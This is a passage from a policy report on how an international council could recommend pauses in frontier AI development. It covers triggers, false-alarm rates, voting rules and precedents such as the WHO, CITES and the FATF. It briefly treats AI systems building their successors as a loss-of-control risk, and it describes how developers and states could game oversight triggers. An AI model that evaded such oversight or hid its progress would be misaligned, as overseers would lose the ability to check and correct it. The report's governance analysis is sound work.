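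This trigger has a political advantage. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global governance may be feasible only in a crisis. But the trigger applies only after something has gone wrong.

### Automated AI research as the trigger

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. A trigger based on the automation of AI research could signal this risk earlier than an incident would. It could read: "a developer's models complete more than half of the research tasks in Annex C without human help, or the developer's rate of progress on agreed tests doubles within twelve months."

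The second part may already have happened. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that METR found Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR named AI assistance as one of the causes. A body with this trigger would have had to review Anthropic in 2026. It is much less clear whether the body should then have recommended a pause, because developers have no common method for deciding when a model can safely help train the next one.

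A company could keep its official level of automation low by having an employee approve each step without reading it. The body could instead ask how long employees spent on the work and how often they changed or rejected what the model did. It could also repeat a sample of the tasks itself. Companies would still have reasons to understate their progress, though those looking for investors might exaggerate it.

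### Losing the ability to verify as the trigger

Barnett describes several ways countries could lose the ability to check whether others are observing a pause, including the spread of untracked chips, training across many small sites, better algorithms, and governments' refusal to admit inspectors to military data centres.

No one knows how far these trends can go before restraint becomes impossible. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early instead of waiting for a clear point of no return. A trigger could rely on warning signs, such as a successful attack on a monitoring device, a refused inspection, or "an estimated number of untracked chips sufficient for a training run above the threshold".

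That number can be calculated. Suppose a chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed in practice. In 90 days it would complete about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so about 3,200 such chips could finish a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in that time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, about 1,100 chips would be enough a year later. Estimating how many chips have gone missing is harder, because smuggled chips leave few records.

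States could hide chips from the count. A country that was behind could also obstruct inspectors to try to force a pause on the leader. To prevent this, the panel should identify who caused the loss, and the Council should be able to limit its recommendation to that party.

| Trigger | What a body could measure in 2026 | How a party could game it | When it would probably apply |
|---|---|---|---|
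| Capability threshold | Compute, test results, perplexity | Split a run, or add skills after the measurement | During or soon after training |
| Serious incident | Reports and computer logs | Conceal an incident, or stage one | After something has gone wrong |
| Fast automation of AI research | Research tasks done without help, speed of progress | Add token human approval | Before the most dangerous models exist |
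| Loss of the ability to verify | Missing chips, refused inspections, defeated devices | Hide chips, or obstruct inspectors to stop a rival | Before a pause becomes impossible to check, if the signs are chosen well |

An annex could list all four triggers, because a developer that avoided one would often set off another. Any single trigger should be enough to open a review, since a review is much less of a burden than a pause. Recommending a pause should also require a finding about the danger itself.

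### Expert assessment and false alarms

Most reviewed cases will probably turn out to be safe, so even a good test can flag more safe cases than dangerous ones. Nobody has real figures, but suppose that 2% of reviewed cases are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 cases, the test would flag 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones. Only about 25% of the 65 flagged cases would be dangerous.

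A second assessment with the same accuracy would improve this greatly if its mistakes were independent of the first team's:

| | Dangerous cases | Safe cases | Share of flagged cases that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases reviewed | 20 | 980 | |
| Flagged by one assessment | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Flagged by both assessments | about 13 | 2 or 3 | 84% |
| Flagged by at least one of the two | about 19 | about 96 | 17% |

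Requiring both teams to agree reduces false alarms, but the body then overlooks about seven dangerous cases in 20, compared with four under a single assessment. If the second team used similar methods and repeated half of the first team's false alarms, only about 34% of the cases flagged by both would be dangerous. The teams should therefore come from different institutions and use different tests.

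In the clause above, another 14-day assessment would move the Council's meeting from day 18 to day 32, and the attack on Hugging Face took three days. To avoid leaving a dangerous project running, the panel could request a 14-day hold as soon as the first team flagged a case, while a second team checked it. In the illustration, 49 safe projects out of 1,000 would then stop for two weeks, but only two or three would face a recommendation for a longer pause. A body that reviewed 20 cases a year would impose about one unnecessary hold annually.

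Better triggers would also help. If 20% of the cases that reached the panel were dangerous instead of 2%, 80% of the cases that a single assessment flagged would be dangerous.

The instrument also has to specify who sits on the panel. The Tribune's opinion article *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* argues that those who profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks. A clause could name "two national safety institutes, neither from a state that hosts the developer", which would be quick, though such institutes may lack access to the model. It could instead name "nine experts who have not worked for a frontier developer in the past two years". Those experts would be more independent, but some would lack recent experience of frontier models.

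International scientists may struggle to agree. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes AI's effects as harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled with national rivalries. The mandate should therefore put a narrow question to the panel. Finke notes that if experts had to estimate the chance of human extinction over 25 years, governments could easily reject how they weighted the different risks. Asking "Can the developer reliably stop this model?" leaves less to dispute.

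### Convening the states

The Council could meet automatically after the panel's finding or only when governments requested it. Automatic meetings would prevent a powerful state from keeping a case off the agenda. A rule such as "at the request of one-third of members" would avoid unnecessary meetings, but each government might wait for another to ask. The clause could combine the two by requiring a meeting after a positive finding and allowing one-third of members to call one after a negative finding.

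The UN Security Council is a poor substitute for an AI body that can recommend a pause. It discussed AI in September 2026, and IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* complains that its mandate for peace and security kept many of AI's harms out of the discussion. In an extreme case, the American and Chinese vetoes would be a bigger obstacle than the mandate. If the Council is deadlocked over a threat to peace, the General Assembly can hold an emergency session within 24 hours, but it has no technical staff to prepare the decision.

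Speed also depends on procedural details that drafters tend to leave for later. Each member should name a representative and a deputy who can join a secure video call at short notice and vote without waiting for new instructions. A quorum of half the members would stop a minority from blocking a decision by staying away.

### Voting rules

The choice of voting rule depends on whether the parties are more worried about an unnecessary recommendation or a failure to act. The table assumes a council of 15 members that includes the United States and China.

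| Rule | Speed | Legitimacy | Risk of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Slow, since every objection needs an answer | High, because every member has agreed | Any one member can block |
| Two-thirds majority | Fast once debate ends | Fairly high, if the members represent different regions | Six members together can block |
| Expert panel alone | Fastest | Low among governments that disagree, since nobody elected the experts | No state can block, although states may influence who is appointed |
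| Consent of the states that host frontier developers | Depends on Washington and Beijing | Low among other countries | Either host state can block |

The practical reason to require the host states' consent is that their governments can do most to carry out a recommendation. António Guterres warned that the capacity to weaponise AI is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, the news agency dpa-AFX reports. But if the two countries' governments had to consent, the one whose company caused the alarm could stop the Council from recommending a pause. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an opinion article in Mail & Guardian, adds that countries in Africa and the wider Global South mostly use frontier models without making them, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the harm. These countries would have little reason to respect a decision that two others made on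 their behalf.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe its decision-making as based on consensus, but its conference of member states can decide an important matter by a two-thirds majority if it still hasn't reached agreement after a 24-hour delay. In 2018, over Russia's opposition, members voted 82 to 24 to let the inspectorate identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. An AI council could borrow the one-day delay, which gives a host state time to negotiate without giving it a veto.

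Experts acting alone are best suited to requesting very short pauses. Finke expects governments to see a powerful expert council as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less willing to join. The panel could therefore be allowed to request the 14-day hold, while anything longer would need a Council vote. A host state that lost the vote could attach its reasons to the published decision.

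### Addressees and activities

Addressing a recommendation to states respects their authority over companies, but a ministry may take weeks to pass it on to a developer. Addressing developers directly is faster but may raise a legal problem, because competition law can forbid rivals to restrict production together. The Tribune's article asks whether American antitrust law could obstruct a coordinated slowdown. The Council should address its recommendation to both states and developers, and ask host states to confirm that compliance is lawful.

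A recommendation to pause also has to specify which companies it covers. If it covers only the developer whose model caused the alarm, competitors gain an advantage and might make the same mistake. If it covers everyone, it may punish companies with better safeguards. The wording could depend on the cause, with "the developer concerned" used for a fault in one company's test network and "all developers training models above the threshold" for a weakness in a common training method.

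If a government chooses the wrong activity to suspend, the developer may have to stop others too. In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time and, according to Biometric Update, disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Before voting on a pause, the Council should ask the developer which activities it can stop separately.

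There are at least three possible scopes:

- "The use of the named model in research to improve other models." This leaves most of the company's work alone and addresses self-improvement directly, but it is difficult to check from outside.
- "New training runs above the threshold." Inspectors could check this more easily, although developers could continue to improve existing models.
- "All frontier development." This closes most gaps and costs the most. It might also stop research that would make models safer.

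Anthropic began testing a version of the narrowest scope in November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of its successors. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that models judged safe for internal use may still do security and safety research during those 14 days. The company separately delayed its next large training run but continued small-scale research. Both exceptions would be useful in an international clause, as would one for urgent repairs to products already in use.

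A longer pause should have a broader scope. Barnett thinks governments could not restrain AI for more than a few months without also restricting some research, because better algorithms would undermine any limit on compute. If the dangerous model already exists, the Council also has to address its use, because a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The Council could ask the developer to keep the model in secure storage and let inspectors monitor the computers that could run it. This would be better than asking for deletion, which would not reassure other states because there is no reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

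### Duration and conditions for ending

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that American law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop the next one, and that the responsible agency be able to extend it. A similar period would suit a first recommendation to pause, because it would give investigators time to find a fault without asking a company to stop indefinitely.

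How a recommended pause ends matters as much as how many days it lasts. If the recommendation lapses automatically, any six members of the 15-member council can end it by refusing to renew it. If it continues until two-thirds vote to lift it, six members can prolong it indefinitely. States with frontier developers are more likely to support automatic expiry, but companies that know the end date may spend the pause preparing to restart at full speed.

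Earlier treaties offer little guidance on better conditions for ending a whole agreement. Finke examined eight arms and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for this. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied country can leave. Finke then graded several possible conditions by how accurately they would reflect the danger and how easily the parties could verify them. The wordings below are illustrative.

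| Condition | Possible wording | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | "The pause ends after 90 days." | Low | High |
| No further incidents | "The pause ends after 60 days without a serious incident." | Medium | High |
| Progress on safety | "The pause ends when two independent teams confirm that the developer has corrected the fault." | High | Medium |
| Joint development | "The pause ends when the Parties have set up a jointly supervised AI project." | Medium | High |

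The condition for ending a pause of a few months should concern the fault that caused it. Scher and colleagues, whose treaty would last much longer, suggest waiting until there have been years of success in solving alignment problems (problems in making AI systems reliably do what people intend), but hardly any temporary pause could meet that test.

A time limit on testing can produce false confidence. Finke describes a trial by Zou and colleagues in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A condition that required only the private trial would have let the developer resume too soon. A safer condition would require both kinds of test and state how many successful attacks the Council would tolerate.

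Conditions can also give one party too much influence. If a pause ends only when a particular country joins a joint project, that country can prolong the pause by staying out. For longer limits, Finke proposes a two-stage approach in which restrictions start at once and a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The parties would have five years to agree, with a possible extension of two. That would make sense for a treaty, but a council whose recommendation lasts 90 days should write the conditions on the first day, because companies will be less willing to stop if they don't know what would let them start again.

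### Follow-up

The body can require a developer to reply to a recommendation while leaving it free to refuse. The wording "shall reply within seven days" would be enough for the body to learn who had agreed. The wording "shall publish its decision, the activities it has stopped and the evidence that others may examine" would also let competitors judge whether to do the same. Some security details would have to remain confidential.

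A government that accepts a recommendation to pause could use technical means to carry it out. In one form of the pause button, each chip can perform only a limited number of operations before its owner needs a new licence, even if the chip is offline. During a pause, the licensing authority could refuse to renew licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that a version based on chip firmware could be ready within a year, but skilled attackers might forge licences or alter the firmware. Tamper-resistant hardware would take longer. Such a system could enforce an order as easily as a recommendation, so the parties should decide separately who may use it.

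The California proposal would require an investigation after every emergency order. An international body should likewise investigate after every pause it recommends, and should also investigate cases in which it did not recommend one. After a few years it would have real figures to replace the assumed 2%, 80% and 5%, and could change its triggers accordingly.

### The case for a pause, and the objections

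A pause gives investigators time to find out what went wrong, and lets researchers study a new model before it helps build another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices such as how carefully developers train and test their models. If that is right, extra time is valuable as long as developers use it for safety. Yet according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

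Finke's estimate that America leads China by about seven months gives some support to Amodei's worry. If American companies stopped for 90 days and Chinese companies continued at the same speed, the lead would shrink to about four months. A second 90-day pause would reduce it to about one month. Companies also compete within a country, and OpenAI said that its own pause in September hurt its competitive position.

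The Council could answer this by making a long pause conditional: "The recommendation takes effect when developers in both host states have agreed to it." It could also let a party withdraw if a country outside the agreement was catching up. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. The Mail & Guardian's article treats the mistrust between Washington and Beijing as a reason for internationally verified standards. These replies are persuasive for a short hold, which gives up little of the lead, and for a longer pause that both sides can check, but they do not justify a long pause that only one side observes.

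Another objection is that during a pause, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding ways to train models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, it would fall by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 during a 90-day pause. Developers could then make a sudden jump in ability when they restarted. Governments that expected a pause might also stockpile chips beforehand.

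Developers would make the same improvements without a pause, so they would probably end up no further ahead than if they had never stopped. The danger is that they would advance faster after the pause, with less time to test each step. Finke proposes raising the compute limit gradually instead of removing it at once. The Council could therefore recommend a staged restart, with tests between the stages, and ask developers to declare any chips installed during the pause. After a year without limits on research, however, so much progress could have accumulated that a gradual restart would be hard to enforce.

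A pause may also come too late. If a developer has already released a dangerous model's weights, the Council's recommendation will not get them back, and Barnett regards such a release as almost impossible to reverse. Governments may wait for a disaster before they agree to anything.

The main reply is to use early triggers and make preparations that are useful even if no pause follows, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report their progress. A permanent body would also save the time needed to create one. IPS Journal's article points out that governments set up the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, but an AI emergency might leave them only days or weeks. Even a late pause could prevent a more dangerous successor. Acting early means relying on weaker evidence, though. As the false-alarm figures show, governments that accept Barnett's advice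 have to accept that some of the pauses they ask for will prove unnecessary.

Some critics think any temporary measure is too weak. The American congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. A ban would avoid repeated arguments about when to stop and restart. But someone would still have to decide which systems were too powerful, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered a widely accepted way to measure this.

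## How non-binding recommendations have worked in other fields

International organisations have made non-binding requests for states to keep their borders open during epidemics, stop buying wildlife from a particular country, treat another country's banks with suspicion, and end a method of fishing. States ignored some of these requests within days and followed others almost completely, depending largely on what they stood to lose by refusing.

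Counting the states that comply can be misleading. Nepal, for example, complies with any moratorium on ocean fishing because it has no coast. Similarly, 190 states without frontier AI developers could comply with a recommendation to pause frontier development, but the pause would achieve nothing if the United States and China refused. A better test is whether states that wanted to do something else complied anyway.

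| Body | What it can do | Legal basis | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Recommend health measures and advise on travel | International Health Regulations, Articles 12 and 15 | The Director-General, with expert advice |
| CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species | Recommend that members suspend wildlife trade with a country | Article XIII and Resolution Conf. 14.3 | A standing committee of member states |
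| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Call for financial countermeasures against a country | No treaty; its own Recommendation 19 | Its members, by consensus |
| UN General Assembly | Recommend action on almost any matter within the UN's scope | UN Charter, Article 10 | Member states, by vote |
| International Seabed Authority | Order a suspension of mining on its experts' recommendation | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, Articles 162 and 165 | A council of 36 states |
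| International Whaling Commission | Set catch limits that bind every member that does not object | 1946 whaling convention, Article V | Three-quarters of the votes cast |

### The WHO's travel advice

Once the WHO's Director-General declares an international health emergency, he can issue temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he extends them. States may take stricter measures than the WHO advises. But under Article 43 of the International Health Regulations, quoted in *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?*, those measures must not restrict travel more than "reasonably available alternatives" would. A state that seriously disrupts travel must also give the WHO its reasons.

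The WHO's procedure can be fast. In 2026, the Director-General declared an Ebola emergency in central Africa on 17 May and convened his expert committee on 19 May, according to allAfrica's *Emergency Committee Recommendations Regarding the Epidemic of Ebola Virus* (2026). He issued recommendations on 22 May, five days after the declaration. The illustrative pause clause would take up to 18 days, partly because governments have to meet and vote. allAfrica's *Second Meeting of the Ihr Emergency Committee* (2026) shows that when the WHO revised its advice in August, it marked each item as new, modified or extended. An AI council that renewed a pause could do the same, so that developers would see at once what had changed.

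Compliance has been much less impressive. In August 2014, during an earlier Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the WHO advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, searched government websites and wrote to embassies to find out what states had done. Of the 187 states with usable data, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in the worst-affected countries, and 15 more imposed other substantial restrictions, such as quarantine. In total, 31% exceeded or disregarded the advice.

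The 43 included ten high-income countries, among them Australia and Canada. In the Americas, 15 of 35 states banned entry, compared with one of 53 in the WHO's European region. Rhymer and Speare collected their data about seven months after the WHO's declaration, when some governments had already relaxed their rules, so the figures may understate restrictions at their peak. Many of the other 69% may never have wanted a ban, so the WHO's advice may not be why they complied.

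Private companies ignored the advice too. The article *Ebola* reports that airlines suspended flights despite the WHO's objections, and that Liberia's incoming flights fell from 27 a week to six. This made it harder to bring in medical supplies and health workers.

Compliance was worse during COVID-19. On 30 January 2020, the WHO declared an emergency and recommended no travel restrictions. *The adoption of international travel measures* (Grépin, Song et al., 2024) found that over 60% of the WHO's 194 members had already adopted some travel measure by then. Some only took travellers' temperatures, which the WHO did not oppose, but more than two-thirds of these states had gone beyond health screening. By 18 March, every member had adopted some measure, and about 56% fully closed a land, sea or air border at some point in 2020.

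Not all of these closures defied the WHO, which accepted in late February that restrictions might be justified early in an outbreak, to give a country time to prepare. Counts of countries with restrictions also vary, presumably because the researchers used different definitions. *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* cites 174 countries, territories and areas with restrictions by 23 March 2020, while *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* cites 96 countries with border measures by 3 April. An AI body should define compliance before it recommends a pause, or a developer could stop its largest training run, continue ten smaller ones and claim to have complied.

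An alarm can also lead governments to do what the body advises against. Grépin and colleagues cite research linking the WHO's description of COVID-19 as a pandemic to more border restrictions, even after accounting for media attention and reported cases. If an AI council announced that a model was extremely dangerous, a government might try to obtain a similar model before a pause took effect. The council should therefore publish its evidence and the conditions of the pause with the alarm.

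Under the health regulations, states agree to report outbreaks early, and in return other states agree to avoid unnecessary restrictions. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days many countries banned travellers from southern Africa. The bans gave the next government to detect an outbreak a reason to delay reporting it. An AI developer might also report fewer incidents if honest reports led foreign governments to ban its products, regardless of what the international body advised.

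Temporary recommendations can work when they concern few countries, as with polio. Since 2014, the WHO has recommended that Pakistan vaccinate residents before they travel abroad, and Pakistan began requiring vaccination certificates that year. It had another reason to do so, because countries such as India and Saudi Arabia ask Pakistani travellers for proof of vaccination. But the emergency has lasted much longer than "temporary" suggests. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) reports another three-month extension from 21 August 2026. AI companies could reasonably fear that a 90-day pause would be renewed in the same way.

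The comparison with AI is imperfect because almost any government can close a border, whereas only a few companies can build a frontier model, so observers would have fewer actors to watch. But governments that close their borders in an epidemic and developers that keep training both believe they will be worse off if they follow the advice and others do not. The WHO has little to offer governments in return for following it. Rhymer and Speare call the lack of any clear penalty a weakness of the regulations.

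### Suspending trade under CITES

CITES makes a country's access to foreign buyers depend on its conduct. Its secretariat first raises a problem with the government, which usually has to produce an action plan. TRAFFIC's *How is CITES sharpening its teeth for better compliance* describes a suspension of trade as the last resort, for governments that persistently fail to solve the problem. According to a CITES procedural document, a suspension takes effect on the day the standing committee endorses the decision. The secretariat then notifies all members, and the suspension stays in place until the committee is satisfied.

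John Scanlon, who ran the CITES secretariat from 2010 to 2018, points out that nothing in the treaty obliges members to apply a trade suspension. It works only if importing countries refuse the goods. The South African research institute SAIIA (2016) notes that exporters can also evade controls with forged permits or by passing off wild animals as captive-bred.

Mexico's case was unusually quick. On 27 March 2023, CITES recommended that members suspend commercial trade with Mexico in all listed species, because Mexico had an inadequate plan for stopping the illegal fishing that was killing the vaquita, a nearly extinct porpoise. The recommendation threatened exports such as reptile skins. Mexico submitted a better plan, and CITES lifted the suspension on 13 April, 17 days after recommending it. But writing a plan is easier than getting illegal nets out of the water, and an AI council that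 ended a pause when a developer promised better safeguards would also risk that the promise might not be carried out.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Holding governments accountable for their commitments* examined three rounds of CITES trade reviews for seahorses, covering 78 countries. Many provided very little information or did not take part. The paper still describes the threat of suspension as an unusually strong measure for a global agreement. Scanlon thinks the system has made countries carry out the treaty much faster than they otherwise would have, although it has not achieved universal compliance. He has long experience of CITES but also an interest in its reputation, and nobody can observe what the same countries would have done without the threat.

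Some countries fail to comply because they lack money or staff. tralac's *CITES meeting takes bold decisions in fight against illicit wildlife trafficking* reports trade suspensions against Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Venezuela for making too little progress on wildlife laws. A suspension pressures such a government but does not train its inspectors. SAIIA counted 27 countries that received suspensions at one meeting, 16 of them in Africa. Some years later, Voigt and Scanlon counted 31 suspensions, all against developing states.

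Richer members have been harder to discipline. In November 2023, the committee considered cases involving the European Union, Britain and China. Scanlon reports that wider arguments drew attention away from many of the important questions, including whether breeding stock in the EU was of legal origin. Canada and China also insisted that CITES should judge members only by the treaty, not by later resolutions, which are non-binding. China might make the same argument against an AI council, so negotiators should write the duty to consider and answer recommendations into the founding text.

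The main difference from AI is that wildlife exporters usually depend more on their buyers than the buyers depend on them. A country can manage without imported seahorses, but a ban on American AI would deprive its hospitals, banks and software companies of tools they use every day.

### How the FATF uses foreign banks

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and later to fight terrorist financing too. It has no treaty and cannot fine a government. Its members assess each other's laws and agree action plans with countries that have serious weaknesses. Three times a year, the FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring and a "black list" of high-risk countries. In the worst cases, it calls on all countries to apply countermeasures, such as forbidding their banks to open branches in the listed country.

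Much of the FATF's power comes from banks. A bank that accepts dirty money can face heavy fines in its own country, so it checks customers from a listed country more carefully or refuses them. The IMF economists Kida and Paetzold estimated in 2021 that being put on the grey list reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Pakistan was on the list from June 2018 to October 2022 and left after completing two plans with a total of 34 required actions. By the FATF's own count, 55 of the 68 countries it had publicly identified by October 2018 had made enough reforms to come off its lists.

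Calls for countermeasures have a worse record. The FATF first made one against Iran in February 2009. It suspended the measures in June 2016, after Iran agreed to an action plan, and restored them fully in February 2020 because Iran had not passed the required laws. North Korea has also stayed on the black list for years. The FATF reserves countermeasures for governments that have already resisted everything else, so this record does not prove that tougher measures work less well. Iran and North Korea were also under other sanctions and had less foreign finance to lose.

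Investors could put similar pressure on AI developers, which need a lot of money for data centres. A loan agreement could include this clause: "The Lender may withhold further payments while the Borrower continues an activity that the Council has recommended pausing." But no law makes a lender responsible for a dangerous training run the way banks are responsible for laundered money. A developer with large profits or a wealthy parent company could also do without the loan.

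### Driftnets and whales

Non-binding resolutions by the UN General Assembly helped end large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas. In the 1980s, ships from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan caught squid and other fish in the North Pacific with driftnets, which hang in the water like curtains and can stretch for tens of kilometres. The nets also killed dolphins, seabirds and turtles. In December 1989, the Assembly recommended a moratorium on large-scale driftnet fishing by mid-1992 unless states could show that conservation measures worked. A second resolution, in December 1991, called for a complete moratorium by the end of 1992.

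Japan announced in November 1991 that it would comply, and the three fleets stopped around the deadline. A few ships continued illegally, and patrols were still finding them many years later. The resolutions had no legal force, but the United States backed them with the High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act, passed in November 1992. The act closed American ports to driftnet ships and allowed the president to ban fish imports from countries that kept using the nets. Congress had already passed weaker measures and threatened trade restrictions.

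Monitoring also began before the final vote. Under agreements with the United States, the fleets had accepted foreign observers and satellite transmitters on some ships, so governments already had data on what the nets killed. Only three fleets had to change for the moratorium to work.

The driftnet case is the most encouraging precedent for a body that can recommend a pause, but the incentives were different. Driftnet fishing was a small part of the Japanese economy, and the United States, the most powerful country in the dispute, wanted it to end. Frontier AI is far more valuable, and the United States is one of the countries that would have to stop.

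The moratorium on commercial whaling had a stronger legal form. On 23 July 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The limits bound every member except those that objected within the allowed time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, which exempted some of the most important whaling states.

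Japan later withdrew its objection, largely because it risked losing access to fishing grounds in US waters under American law. But the United States was already reserving those waters for its own boats, so it soon had little access left to withhold. Japan continued to catch whales under an exception for scientific research, then left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Norway, which had kept its objection, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The rule still had an effect, since most of the world stopped commercial whaling, but the right to object made it little stronger than a recommendation for states determined to continue.

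An AI treaty with the same right to object would probably bind every country except those that host frontier developers. Negotiators might still prefer it to a non-binding recommendation, because a state that wanted to opt out would have to object openly and by a deadline. They should leave out any equivalent of the research exception, because a developer could describe almost any training run as safety research.

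### Emergency orders on the seabed

Under the law of the sea, an expert commission can recommend that the International Seabed Authority's council issue an emergency order, which can suspend or change a mining operation, if mining threatens serious harm to the ocean. The council must treat the recommendation as a priority. Under the rules for mineral exploration, the secretary-general can also impose temporary measures, which last up to 90 days or until the council acts.

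Another useful provision requires a company to guarantee, before it tests its mining equipment, that it has the money and technical ability to obey an emergency order. An AI agreement could say: "Before starting a training run above the threshold, the Developer shall demonstrate that it can stop the run within one hour and store the model securely." The body would then know before an emergency whether the developer could stop the run.

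The system has no compliance record, because by 2025 commercial mining under the Authority had not begun and the council had never issued an emergency order. The United States has not joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for seabed mining in international waters. Days later, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one. An AI developer could similarly move its work to a country outside an agreement, although relocating a large data centre takes longer than applying for a permit.

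### Why some recommendations changed behaviour

The fleets that gave up driftnets risked losing customers or foreign money, as did most of the countries on the FATF's lists, whereas governments that closed their borders against the WHO's advice risked mainly criticism. The consequences of refusing seem to have mattered more than whether a measure was legally binding, since Japan responded to American pressure over both driftnets, where the international request was voluntary, and whaling, where the rule was binding but allowed objections.

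These consequences usually depended on national law. In 1993, the CITES standing committee urged members to consider stricter measures against China and Taiwan, up to a trade ban, over the sale of rhino horn and tiger parts there. An American law, the Pelly Amendment, allowed President Clinton to act on this recommendation immediately, and in 1994 he banned wildlife imports from Taiwan. He did not impose the same ban on China, a much larger trading partner. He lifted the ban on Taiwan in 1995 after it tightened its controls.

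Publicity alone does little to make governments follow a recommendation. Few international recommendations have had more attention than the WHO's advice against travel restrictions in early 2020, yet many governments didn't follow it. Publicity may still change what voters want. Grépin and colleagues describe an American study in which people generally supported travel restrictions, but less so once they learned that the WHO opposed them. An AI council should therefore explain its recommendation to the public as well as send it to governments.

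Having few targets helps, because other states can see who has complied and concentrate their pressure. A recommendation on frontier AI development would have few targets, but they may be powerful, and none of these precedents shows a recommendation making both of the world's strongest economies give up something they considered vital. The successes also took months or years, whereas an AI pause might need to start within days.

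### Making access to markets conditional

Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026 that AI companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets, allAfrica reported. Mia Mottley wanted Barbados's "kill switch" written into the sale, and agreed that a laboratory should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank there.

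Macron's condition would not make a company follow a recommendation to pause, because the Paris Call does not mention an international council. A developer could sign the principles, keep its market access and still refuse to pause. A country that wanted to support the council could adopt a more direct rule: "A developer that continues an activity named in a pause recommendation may not place a new frontier model on the market until it stops."

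The developer's loss would depend on the size of the market. A developer that earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, would lose about $2.5 billion if it lost all its EU sales for 90 days, and less if the rule blocked only new models. It might accept either loss if it thought that three more months of training would put it ahead of its rivals for years. Barbados alone could impose almost no cost, so small countries would have to act together or rely on a large market.

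Customers might also resent a ban. After the American order against Anthropic in June 2026, Macron said nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. European customers could make the same complaint about a ban by Brussels. Countries could reduce the harm by blocking only new models, so that existing services keep running, and by agreeing in advance which hospitals and utilities would be exempt.

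Excluded companies or their governments might challenge a ban at the World Trade Organization. Scanlon notes that nobody has brought such a case against a CITES suspension in the treaty's 50 years, although countries have threatened to. Trade in AI is worth far more than trade in wildlife, so governments would have more reason to sue. A ban would be easier to defend if it applied the same test to domestic and foreign developers.

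### What the European Commission could do

The European Commission already has some of the necessary powers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate such a model and ask its provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's sale, or to withdraw or recall the model. The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the example above, 3% would be $1.5 billion. These powers began to apply in August 2026.

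The Act does not require the Commission to respond to an international body, but it does provide for a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The panel could use a finding by the international council's experts as evidence for an alert, and the Commission could then open an evaluation, without any change to the law. To make the link automatic, the EU would need a new provision such as: "Within ten days of a pause recommendation, the Commission shall open an evaluation of the named model or publish its reasons for declining."

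Under that wording, the Commission could disagree with the council but not ignore it. Other countries could give their own regulators the same duty. Legislators are more likely to accept this duty than a law that made every recommendation binding, because it would not give foreign governments control of domestic companies.

The Act gives the Commission much more power over finished models on sale in Europe than over the training of new ones. If a developer trained a model in California and used it only to build the next one, the Commission would have no European sale to block. It could threaten the company's other products only if those broke the Act themselves. Its powers would therefore be least useful against the automated research that worries many supporters of a pause. An evaluation might also take longer than a 90-day pause.

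### Restricting the supply of chips

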